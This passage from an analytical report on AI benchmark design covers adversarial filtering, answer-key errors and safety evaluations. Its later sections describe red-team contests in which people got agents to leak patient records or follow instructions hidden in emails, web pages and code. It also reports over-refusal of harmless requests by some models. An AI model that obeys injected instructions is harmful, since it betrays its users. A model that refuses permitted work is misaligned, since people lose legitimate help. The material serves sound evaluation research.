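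McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, examined how easily a benchmark could mislead someone who relies on it for a decision. They read the public documentation of 26 language-model benchmarks, some on safety and some on general ability, and listed 57 ways a benchmark can fail its users, along with 196 countermeasures. Experts estimate the severity of each failure mode on a scale from 0 to 1, and its likelihood starts at 1. A countermeasure lowers one or both, and the benchmark earns points for the reduction in risk. For example, developers who can run a test as often as they like can tune a model to it, a failure with a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, limits such runs. The reviewers judged that this cuts the likelihood by 70%, which earns AILuminate about 0.6 points.

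The resulting scale, BenchRisk, runs from 0 to 100. AILuminate averaged 74, while two other safety sets, AIRBench and RealToxicityPrompts, averaged 34 and 25. No benchmark scored above 59 for comprehensiveness, and 16 of the 26 had done nothing about a task definition too broad for their items to cover. Designers could fix that without writing new items, by claiming to test only what their items cover. Scores were lower for longevity, meaning how long a benchmark stays informative. All but two benchmarks scored 28 or less, largely because academics publish their items so that others can repeat the work, and developers can then train on them.

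BenchRisk scores are judgements about precautions, and nobody has measured how well they predict bad decisions. When five of the reviewers separately scored the same benchmark, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some of the reviewers had helped to create three of the benchmarks, including AILuminate, which ranked first. The low scores for coverage are more convincing than the exact ranking because they match what Yu and colleagues found by another method in a much larger collection.

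### When nearly every model passes

OpenAI's Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation consists of requests for material that the company's policies forbid, such as hateful content or advice on breaking the law. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported that recent models scored close to perfectly and that the set was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. The reasoning version of GPT-5 scored slightly below its predecessor, o3, in one category of requests about personal data and slightly above it in another, and OpenAI treated neither difference as meaningful. The company planned to stop publishing the results and to rely instead on Production Benchmarks, a harder set.

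A score near 100% may mean that the models have learnt to handle the risk, or only that they have learnt to recognise the kind of request that a policy expert writes. Small differences between models also take many items to detect. Evaluators would need about 55,000 items per model to have an 80% chance of telling a failure rate of 0.3% from one of 0.4%. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on 70,000 harmful prompts, and they gave harmless responses 99.28% and 99.18% of the time. The difference was statistically significant, but when the company examined the responses it found no meaningful difference in safety.

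Capability sets saturate too, with more worrying consequences. Anthropic has retired CyberGym, an earlier test in which models reproduced known software flaws. On another exploit-writing test, Claude Mythos 5.1 produced a full working attack in 245 of 250 trials. A high score on such a test removes a reason for reassurance but does not show how much more the model can do. Anthropic had the same problem when it assessed whether Opus 4.6 could do AI research on its own. The model had passed most of the thresholds based on tasks that experts had chosen, so the company relied mainly on further expert judgement, in the form of qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 of its own staff. None of them thought Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level research job.

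### Prompts that were meant to be harder

Anthropic's standard refusal set was also close to saturation when the company tested Opus 4.6, so it built a "higher-difficulty" version. It generated new synthetic prompts for 14 of the 15 topics, leaving out high-yield explosives, which it had only just added to the standard set. It then made the harmful requests less explicit and gave the harmless ones academic framing and elaborate justifications. In the published example of a harmful request, asking for help in drawing teenagers into sex work becomes a question about offering young people housing and jobs while "maintaining communication control". The new set had 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts per topic, or 140,000 in all.

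A prompt counted as harder if its wording hid the intent better or made an innocent question look more suspicious. Models were expected to find these prompts harder, and readers can check that prediction against Anthropic's own results. The table gives the share of harmless responses to harmful requests. It covers only English because Anthropic did not run the higher-difficulty set in other languages.

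| Model | Standard set, February 2026 | Standard set after illegal drugs joined it | Higher-difficulty set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.00% | – | 98.62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.60% | – | 98.40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.48% | – | 99.28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.11% | 98.37% | 99.18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 98.00% | 99.27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 97.64% | 99.14% |

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners for defensive security work, looked safer on the supposedly harder prompts, scoring 99.14% on them and 97.84% on the standard set across all languages. But Anthropic had added a category on illegal and controlled substances only to the standard set, and Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the prompts in that category. In a set of 16 equal categories, a 25% failure rate in one takes about 1.6 points off the total, which is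 enough to explain the gap. The comparison therefore doesn't show that disguising a request makes it easier to refuse.

The February results are a fairer test of the prediction, since the two sets then differed by only one topic. Three of the four models did slightly worse on the higher-difficulty prompts, by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, and Opus 4.6 did very slightly better, so the disguises made almost no difference. Adding a topic probably had a larger effect. The failure rate of Opus 4.6 on the standard set in English rose from 0.89% to 1.63% after the update that added illegal drugs as a topic, although Anthropic made other changes to the set at the same time. On that topic, a model has to distinguish advice that reduces harm from advice that enables it, which seems to be harder than recognizing a euphemism.

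The results were different for the harmless half of the new set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused 0.04% of the plain questions in English, but it refused 8.5% of those with elaborate justifications because it tended to treat the extra detail as a cover story. Opus 4.6 refused 0.04% of the elaborate ones. The change in style exposed a serious weakness in only one of the two models, so a designer can't tell how difficult a prompt is just by reading it. McGregor and colleagues also warn that prompts written by language models may favour or penalise particular models in ways that only an experiment would reveal.

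The system card for Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, no longer listed a higher-difficulty set. It still included the standard set, on which Opus 5 scored 96.34%.

### A laboratory trial of expected danger

The largest check of expected risks in biology so far is a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,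 without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

The researchers had picked these models for their scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. In the group with the models, 4 of 77 members (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group with the internet alone. If such scores predicted how much a model helps beginners, the group with the models should have done clearly better. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

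When planning the trial's size, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. All of them overestimated how many beginners would finish and how much the model would help. But the researchers underestimated the beginners at growing cells. They had expected this to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group managed it without one.

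So few participants succeeded that the result is compatible with quite different effects. If language models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. There were also signs of a modest benefit: 69% of the model group succeeded at growing cells, and more people in that group than in the internet group completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. An analysis pooling all five tasks estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after seeing the main result, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

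They offer two explanations for the gap between the benchmark scores and the laboratory results. The first is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while beginners may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and participants using the models ordered the right materials no more often than the internet group did. The second is that the participants, who had four hours of training in using the models, got less out of them than practised users would have. The trial can't distinguish between the first explanation, which would mean that benchmarks exaggerate the danger, and the second, which would mean that the trial understates it.

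Its result also applies only to models from mid-2025. Participants did most of their work with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived when the trial was more than half over. Later models are much stronger. On one test of computational biology, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.1%, and the version before it scored 28.5%. Hong and colleagues caution against using their figures as a worst-case estimate, and a developer couldn't use them to clear a model released in late 2026.

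### Testing for harms that have not happened

Developers need to test for catastrophic harms before they occur, even if experts misjudge difficulty this badly. There are no logs of AI-assisted epidemics from which to draw test items, and the first such epidemic could kill a great many people. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. In 2025, several companies, including OpenAI, added safeguards to new models when their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. OpenAI rated the reasoning version of GPT-5 "High" for biological and chemical capability, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice to cause severe harm. Participants in the laboratory trial gained access to GPT-5 on the day OpenAI published that decision.

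The trial's result doesn't make the decision a mistake. It didn't rule out a considerable effect, and when the feared event is an epidemic, a missing safeguard does far more harm than a needless one. But precaution can also do harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 blocked users who asked it to look for security flaws in source code. Anthropic lifted that restriction for Opus 5 because finding such flaws is a routine part of making software secure.

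Developers can also observe outcomes without waiting for a disaster. Hong and colleagues took their scenario from a threat model, replaced the dangerous parts with safe ones, and observed what people managed to do. The results corrected earlier guesses about how hard the tasks would be. Trials like this are slow, and a model can be out of date before the results appear, so benchmarks will often be the only evidence available at release.

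The defence of choosing test items by expected risk is strongest for harms that are rare, severe and irreversible. It does not justify relying on expectation alone for everyday failures, such as deleted files or bad advice about drugs, because deployed models produce these often enough for someone to collect examples.

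## Experiments that keep the questions models get wrong

Researchers have mostly studied outcome selection on tests of reading, law, science and programming, where an answer key makes its effects easy to measure. Their experiments show how far scores fall when a test keeps only the questions a model got wrong, and how this selection changes the model rankings and the quality of the items.

### Dropping the easy items, or writing until the model fails

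Adversarial filtering starts from an existing pool and drops the items that a selecting model handles correctly. AFLite, an algorithm from 2020, does this automatically. Phang and colleagues adapted it for test sets, and their version works like this:

1. The researchers give the selecting model some training on the task, then use it to turn every item into a list of numbers that represents its content.
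2. They split the training examples at random 64 times. Each time, they fit a simple classifier that predicts the answer from those numbers.
3. The classifiers predict the answers to the test items, and the algorithm removes every item that at least 75% of them get right.
4. The algorithm also removes the most predictable training examples, fits new classifiers to the rest and repeats the process until few predictable examples remain.

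The first round usually removed more than half of the test items.

In the other form, people write new items while a model answers them. The writer sees at once whether the model was right and earns a reward if it was wrong. In ANLI, a set built this way, the model must judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Writers worked against BERT-Large in the first of three rounds and the stronger RoBERTa-Large in the other two. For AdversarialQA, writers devised questions about short passages against each of three models separately. Writers can find failures that no existing pool contains, but their time is expensive, so there are far fewer such sets to study.

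### Eighteen selecting models on four tests

Phang and colleagues used each of 18 language models in turn as the selecting model on four tests. Two, MNLI and SNLI, have the same task as ANLI, and the other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. They then retrained all 18 models, ran them on every filtered set, and averaged the results over repeated runs of both the training and the filtering.

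Scores generally fell as the selecting model got stronger. On the full MNLI test, most models got between 80% and 90% right. On the items left after filtering with the strongest model, no model got more than 45% right, and guessing would give about 33%. Scores fell less on the common-sense tests, where most models stayed well above chance. A few of the weakest models did slightly better as the selecting model got stronger, possibly because a strong model removes different items from the ones a weak model finds easy.

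The ranking of the 18 models also changed with the choice of selecting model, even when the researchers ignored models built on the same base as the selecting one. Chance explains some of this, because all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on the hardest versions of MNLI and SNLI, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. But chance alone would sometimes have moved the selecting model up, which never happened. Nearly every model fell several places on the set filtered with its own base model, except the weakest, which could not fall any further.

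Filtering also changed the kind of item in the test. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI item, and the original designers kept an item only if at least three agreed, so agreement was at least 60%. Agreement averaged 88.5% on the full MNLI test, about 91% among the items that filtering removed first, 87.2% among those kept by the weakest selecting model, and 73.2% among those kept by the strongest. The figures don't show whether the disputed items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several selecting models to spread the disadvantage among them, but they expect disputed items would still accumulate, since filtering favoured such items with every model they tried.

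There is less evidence on human-written items, but it points the same way. On the second and third rounds of ANLI, most models did no better than guessing, though the largest ones did better. RoBERTa-Large, which was used to select the items in those rounds, scored markedly below chance on them, although it scored 89.6% on MNLI.

### Why a low score says so little

RoBERTa-Large's result on ANLI illustrates Bowman's argument that absolute scores on such sets are meaningless as measures of ability. The model scored below chance because the writers had looked for its mistakes, so the score doesn't show that it understood sentences less well than a system that guesses at random.

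Bowman found that some researchers cited ANLI as evidence that language models ignore negation, or that numerical reasoning is difficult for them, without mentioning how its designers had collected the items. AFLite doesn't guarantee a score of zero, the most extreme case, because its simple classifiers are weaker than the full model. But Bowman thinks it can still distort absolute scores by any amount.

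Observed failures also go out of date. In 2017, two researchers added misleading sentences to a reading test and lowered one of the best systems' score to 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same items, but papers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current technology. A safety team would make a similar mistake if it took a low score on a filtered capability test as evidence that a new model can't do something dangerous.

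Bowman left open whether such sets can still rank models, which is a separate question from what their absolute scores mean.

### A judges' exam filtered against Claude Haiku 4.5

The largest model in the 2021 experiments had about 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, found some of the same effects with much stronger models. He used 11,990 multiple-choice questions from the exam for Ukrainian appeal-court judges. Some can be guessed without reading the question, because only one of the four options reads like real law. To remove these, he showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options alone, eight times in shuffled order, and dropped every item it got right at least five times, which left 8,128 items.

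The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the selecting model and four of the others. Chance is 25%.

| Model | Options only, kept items | Options only, dropped items | With the question, kept items | With the question, dropped items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (selecting model) | 20.4 | 80.0 | 57.5 | 80.5 |
| Nova Pro | 23.2 | 64.5 | 58.0 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7 | 61.0 | 54.0 | 79.0 |
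| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 73.0 | 74.0 | 90.5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | 78.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 |

Like RoBERTa-Large, Haiku scored below chance on the items it was used to select. Most of the other models stayed close to chance, so the filter worked for them. But GPT-5.6 still answered more than half of the kept items correctly without seeing the question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested later, reached 49.3%. The exam had been public since 2024, so these models might have memorized it, but Ovcharov checked and found no evidence that memorization explained their scores.

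The filter did find a weakness that models share. Eleven of the twelve other models in the main comparison got more than half of the dropped items right without seeing the question. The twelfth answered "A" 92% of the time, so its answers hardly depended on the options. Among the eleven, those that tended to choose the same options as Haiku lost more from the filtering (correlation about 0.58). This is the overlap in failures that the covariance formula describes, although eleven models are too few to measure it precisely.

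With the question visible, the kept items were harder than the dropped ones for nearly every model. Haiku's loss of 23 points was not unusual, since Llama 3.3 70B lost 25, though GPT-5.6 lost almost nothing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the selecting model is especially disadvantaged under normal scoring, but it does show that a set cleaned with one model may not be clean for a stronger one. This matters when developers test each new model on sets they built with its predecessor. Ovcharov conjectures that filtering against today's best models won't hold against later ones either.

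The bias can also favour the models involved in making a test. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) examined three leading models that helped to build or judge the tests they took, and reports that each ranked itself first. A filter that keeps questions models handle well could have a similar effect. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept a harmful question only if at least two of five model families refused it. This should favour those families, because a refusal is the safe response. *JMedEthicBench* therefore compared each family with three models that had played no part in the filtering, a check that any developer of a filtered set could copy.

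### Hard items that rank models well

Good evidence also supports using hard items. Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, looked for English texts that translation systems handle badly. They had a language model list about 3,000 topics and took short texts on them from the web. Google Translate, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 translated each text, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded all the translations, including its own. Their search method, a simple "bandit" algorithm, mostly tests topics that have looked hard so far but keeps trying new ones.

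The researchers observed that people are poor at predicting what will be hard for a model. A model may handle a text on Baroque music theory without trouble but fail on one about concrete masonry because of the specialised vocabulary. The hardest topic in the search was the difference between a prison and a jail. These findings, like the trial of beginners in the laboratory, are a reason to measure difficulty instead of asking experts to predict it.

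Xu and colleagues then compared the difficult texts with random ones. The difficult texts were better for detecting differences between translation systems, and they produced a ranking closer to the one from the whole collection.

To reconcile this with the unstable rankings in the 2021 experiments, it helps to ask how much one item can reveal about a model. In the simplest version of item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together, the answer is

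information from one item = p × (1 − p)

where p is the model's chance of getting the item right. The information is greatest when p is 50%, where it equals 0.25. At 99% it is only 0.01, so the test would need 25 times as many items to be equally informative. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes the same general point, that an item separates leading models best when its difficulty is close to their ability.

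Making a test harder therefore helps when models score well on it, but only up to a point. Modern translation systems do well on ordinary texts, so harder texts bring the test closer to their level. Filtering MNLI with the strongest model went too far, leaving items on which every model scored close to chance. Filtering changed the ranking of models less on the common-sense tests. Models had scored lower on these tests to begin with, so the filter removed fewer of the items that separated strong models from weak ones.

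The number of models used to select items also matters. Xu and colleagues averaged difficulty over three systems, and topics that were hard for one were usually hard for the others. Out of about 3,000 topics, the ten hardest for any one system ranked, on average, between 10th and 48th for each of the other two. Because of this overlap, no system was at a great disadvantage. A single model filtered the judges' exam, and its overlap with the strongest models was weaker.

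The search results also show regression to the mean. When the researchers spread 6,000 samples across all the topics, the ten that looked hardest had an average difficulty of 35.8 on a 100-point scale, but an independent measurement of those ten gave 16.6. Most topics had received very few samples, so the ten were mostly topics with an unusually bad first result. The guided search sampled promising topics repeatedly, and its estimate of 24.0 for the topics it selected agreed with the independent measurement.

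More sampling doesn't correct a bad grader, however. When the researchers guided the search only by MetricX, an automatic measure of translation quality, the texts got steadily harder according to MetricX but slightly easier according to the language model that graded the translations. The search was finding texts whose translations MetricX scored inaccurately. Averaging the two graders' scores gave a better compromise.

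Developers can also remove both the items that nearly every model fails and those that nearly every model passes. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compares rules of this kind, including one that keeps an item only if its average pass rate across a panel of models lies within a set range, such as 5% to 95%. This rule suits a test meant to rank models, but a safety team might want to keep an item that every model fails.

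### Three public sets and their selecting models

Several well-known tests select questions by observed failure, which readers who see only the scores may not realise. TruthfulQA, published in 2021, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its designers wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on GPT-3 and dropped most of those it got right. They then used this experience to write the "unfiltered" questions, a little under half of the total, without trying them on the model. These were chosen because models were expected to fail them, but the designers had learnt what to expect from GPT-3's failures, so they aren't a fully independent comparison.

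SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of short factual questions. Most of them had to draw a wrong answer from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 to be included.

Humanity's Last Exam has the most elaborate process of the three. It is a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions that the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI published in January 2025. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that experts submitted questions, which leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, tried to answer. A question went on to human review if the models couldn't solve it or, for multiple choice, if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this test. Human reviewers and the organisers then chose the final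 set. The best questions won prizes from a $500,000 fund, with $5,000 for each of the top 50.

The organisers acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". GPT-4o got 2.7% of the final questions right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The models had already got these questions wrong once, and the organisers attribute the few correct answers to chance variation in the models' output. They warn against treating small changes near zero as progress.

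GPT-5, which came out after the exam, scored 25.3%. Part of its lead over o1 is surely real, but o1's score was lowered because it was one of the models used to select the questions, and GPT-5 was not. GPT-5's developers could also have seen the exam's public questions. These scores are from 2025 and don't show how the best models perform now. By the formula above, each question gave about seven times as much information about a model scoring 25% as about one scoring 2.7%, so the exam became better at ranking models as they improved.

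### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

The process behind Humanity's Last Exam has the weakness that the label-error formula predicts, because a good model will usually be marked wrong on a question whose answer key is wrong. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions using a mixture of AI analysis and human review. It found that the answers to 29% (±3.7 percentage points) directly conflicted with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse blamed the exam's incentives and released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

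A conflict with the literature doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, since published papers also contradict one another. In their own check, the organisers found an expert disagreement rate of about 18% for a subset focused on health, chemistry and biology, or 25% with a way of counting closer to FutureHouse's (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 questions, of which 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Others had more than one defensible answer. The answer to one about metal fatigue, for example, depended on whether the solver assumed one million or ten million load cycles, both standard choices.

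Even careful contributors could produce such error rates. About 19% of attempted submissions got past the models. If every faulty question gets past them, faults in only 5% or 6% of attempts would make 29% of the surviving questions faulty. This assumes that the later human review removed sound and faulty questions at the same rate, and that chemistry and biology resemble the other subjects. None of the audits checked the questions the models had answered correctly, so they can't show directly how much the filter contributed to the error rates.

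*HLE-Verified* (2026), a systematic re-check of the exam, distinguishes errors in the question, the final answer and the worked solution. For example, a question may leave out a condition that the solver needs, or a final answer may contradict the solution printed with it. Correcting the answer key would therefore repair only some of the faulty items.

### Programming tasks that models kept failing

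OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified is an example of evaluators looking only at failures. The benchmark has 500 tasks taken from real software projects. In each one, a model must fix a reported problem, and hidden tests check its changes. OpenAI had already cleaned the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks. It later had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

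They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, in one case a specific function name that the task description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The remaining seven had miscellaneous faults.

Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the test. If no other task were faulty, the share of faulty tasks would be more than three times as high among those o3 struggled with as in the full test. A developer who built a "hard" version of the test from o3's failures would have gotten mostly faulty tasks, even though o3 had 64 attempts at each one.

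The faults also limit how high a model can score without inside knowledge. If models could solve none of the 82 tasks that way, the maximum would be 83.6%, and the best models had reached 80.9% by the time of the audit. Some models had inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included a detail from the software's release notes that the tests required but the task description omitted. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

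It later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Human engineers judged 249 of these to be broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken. The best models had passed 80.3%, so they must have passed some of the broken ones, which is possible partly because some tests accept incomplete solutions.

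These errors matter for safety because OpenAI uses coding results in decisions under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Overly strict tests make a model look less capable than it is, and overly lenient ones make it look more capable.

Expert review on this scale is expensive, but reviewers can use the answers of many models to decide where to start. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a method that flags items when the pattern of right and wrong answers across a panel of models doesn't fit the models' estimated abilities. Of the 200 items it flagged most strongly, 95% were mislabelled. In a related test, precision held steady with half as many models in the panel.

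## Red-team sets made from attacks that worked

Red-teamers try an attack, look at the response and try again, much as ANLI's annotators kept writing items until a model got one wrong. Organisers who want a lasting test save the successful attacks, remove duplicates and run the rest on later models.

### From a public contest to a fixed set

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes this process on a large scale. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, ran a public contest with $171,800 in prizes. The UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their own rules in 44 simulated settings. In one setting, they had to get a medical clerk agent to hand over another patient's records. The agents ran on 22 language models, whose names the organisers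 hid from the contestants.

The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which just over 62,000 succeeded. An automated judge gave the first verdict, and human experts handled appeals. To build the benchmark, the organisers applied a stricter automated judge to the successes and sampled up to five attacks for each combination of model and target behaviour. That left 4,700 attacks, about one for every 380 attempts.

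The organisers then ran these attacks on 19 models. Models broke the rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours with one attack per behaviour, and most came close to 100% with ten. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the contest.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up contest in which 464 participants hid instructions in the emails, web pages and code that agents read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it. After removing duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes against 13 models. They kept up to nine successes for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all.

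The researchers removed duplicates by comparing digital fingerprints of the texts, which catches only exact copies. When they searched the successful attacks for near copies, they found 63 that one participant had built on a single template. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A set with thousands of attacks may therefore contain far fewer independent ideas, and a developer who blocks one template can improve a model's score on many items.

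### Which attacks carry over to other models

In both contests, attacks that beat a robust model usually worked on weaker ones, while the reverse was much less common. Dziemian and colleagues kept 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in their contest. Those attacks succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. In the 2025 contest, models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses.

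The mix of source models therefore affects the score. Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5% of the whole benchmark, or about 67 attacks. The 44 attacks taken from Opus make up only 1.6% of the set, but at least half of them worked on it again. They account for at least 22 of its failures. Most of the other attacks came from less robust models. If each model had contributed the same number of attacks, Opus would probably have scored worse.

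Keeping only successes also changed the ranking. During the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest model by a wide margin, with attackers succeeding in 8.5% of attempts. On the saved attacks, its failure rate was 45%, lower than Qwen3 VL's 53% and Nova 1 Premier's 51%. All the models failed more often on the saved set because it contained no unsuccessful attempts. Even so, many of the saved attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the model they had originally worked against, as regression to the mean would predict.

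### The static jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-Red, a language model trained to attack other models, was one of the attacking programs behind the static jailbreak evaluation in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), it was rewarded for causing failures, while a group of defending models was rewarded for resisting and completing their tasks. On a copy of Gray Swan's second contest, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. A fixed set of those human attacks would have missed most of the scenarios in which the model was vulnerable.

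The table shows OpenAI's results on the static prompts, which the attackers had aimed at earlier GPT models. Each figure is the percentage of prompts for which a model refused to give unsafe help. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±5 points or narrower.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
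| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cyber | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

These results are good evidence of one kind of progress. Prompts that nearly always got dangerous biology help from GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever get it from Astra, so an attacker who had saved them would need new ones. But the older models' low scores come partly from the selecting-model handicap, as OpenAI acknowledges. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary, says Astra gets to "move last". The table doesn't show how many new jailbreaks the same attackers would have found if they had spent as long on Astra. The confidence intervals don't account for this either, because they reflect only the uncertainty from using a limited number of prompts.

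For the same reason, Sol's lower score than GPT-5.5 on high-risk biology doesn't prove that Sol was less safe. The attackers may have aimed more of those prompts at Sol. The set may also include prompts that never worked, since OpenAI doesn't state that every prompt had worked against an earlier model, and Sol refused 59% of the cyber prompts.

Comparing the three GPT-6 models with each other is fairer, because the attackers had targeted their predecessors. Astra beat GPT-6 Sol in every category, by 5 to 17 points. Luna beat GPT-6 Sol on cyber prompts, but OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse even legitimate requests. A set containing only attacks can't reveal this tendency, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. A separate biology test suggests that over-refusal doesn't explain Astra's gains in that category. Astra avoided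 needless refusals on 97.8% of harmless requests, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's 98.9%.

### A held-out attacker and attackers that adapt

OpenAI took two precautions against reading too much into the static scores. First, it drew half the prompts in each category from a held-out attacker, one that had produced no training data. A model trained on one attacker's prompts may learn to recognise that attacker's style and remain vulnerable to others.

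The published scores combine the two halves, but they put limits on the held-out results. On high-risk biology, Astra refused at least 94.6% of the held-out prompts, even if all its failures were in that half. GPT-5.6 Sol refused at most 11.6% of them, even if all its refusals were in that half. Astra's improvement on biology must therefore extend to the unfamiliar attacker. On cyber prompts, Astra refused at least 83% of the held-out half, but Sol could have refused anything from 18% to 100%, so the combined scores don't show whether Astra did better there.

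The worry about familiar attackers is serious. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had trained on GPT-Red's prompt injections, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. But it refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks in the static set. The two tests measure different failures, but a reader who knew only the first figure would have expected a much more robust model.

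A held-out attacker doesn't remove the older models' handicap, because its attacks were also aimed at those models. OpenAI's second precaution, a multi-turn test, deals with this better. During the conversation, the attackers change their approach in response to the model's answers, so each model faces attacks fitted to its own behaviour. OpenAI says these attackers weren't used in training and differed a good deal from those that were. Some handicap could remain, since the attackers came from earlier red-team exercises and may be better suited to older models' weaknesses.

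Scores depend on how many attempts the attacker gets, because a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra improved on its predecessors, but its worst-case result was still "far from 100%", according to the commentary cited above. This test predates Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company replaced a benchmark based on the public StrongREJECT set with a harder multi-turn evaluation before it launched GPT-5.4. Both the static and the multi-turn tests ran without the extra filters that OpenAI uses in its products, so neither score measures how often an attack would succeed against the complete system.

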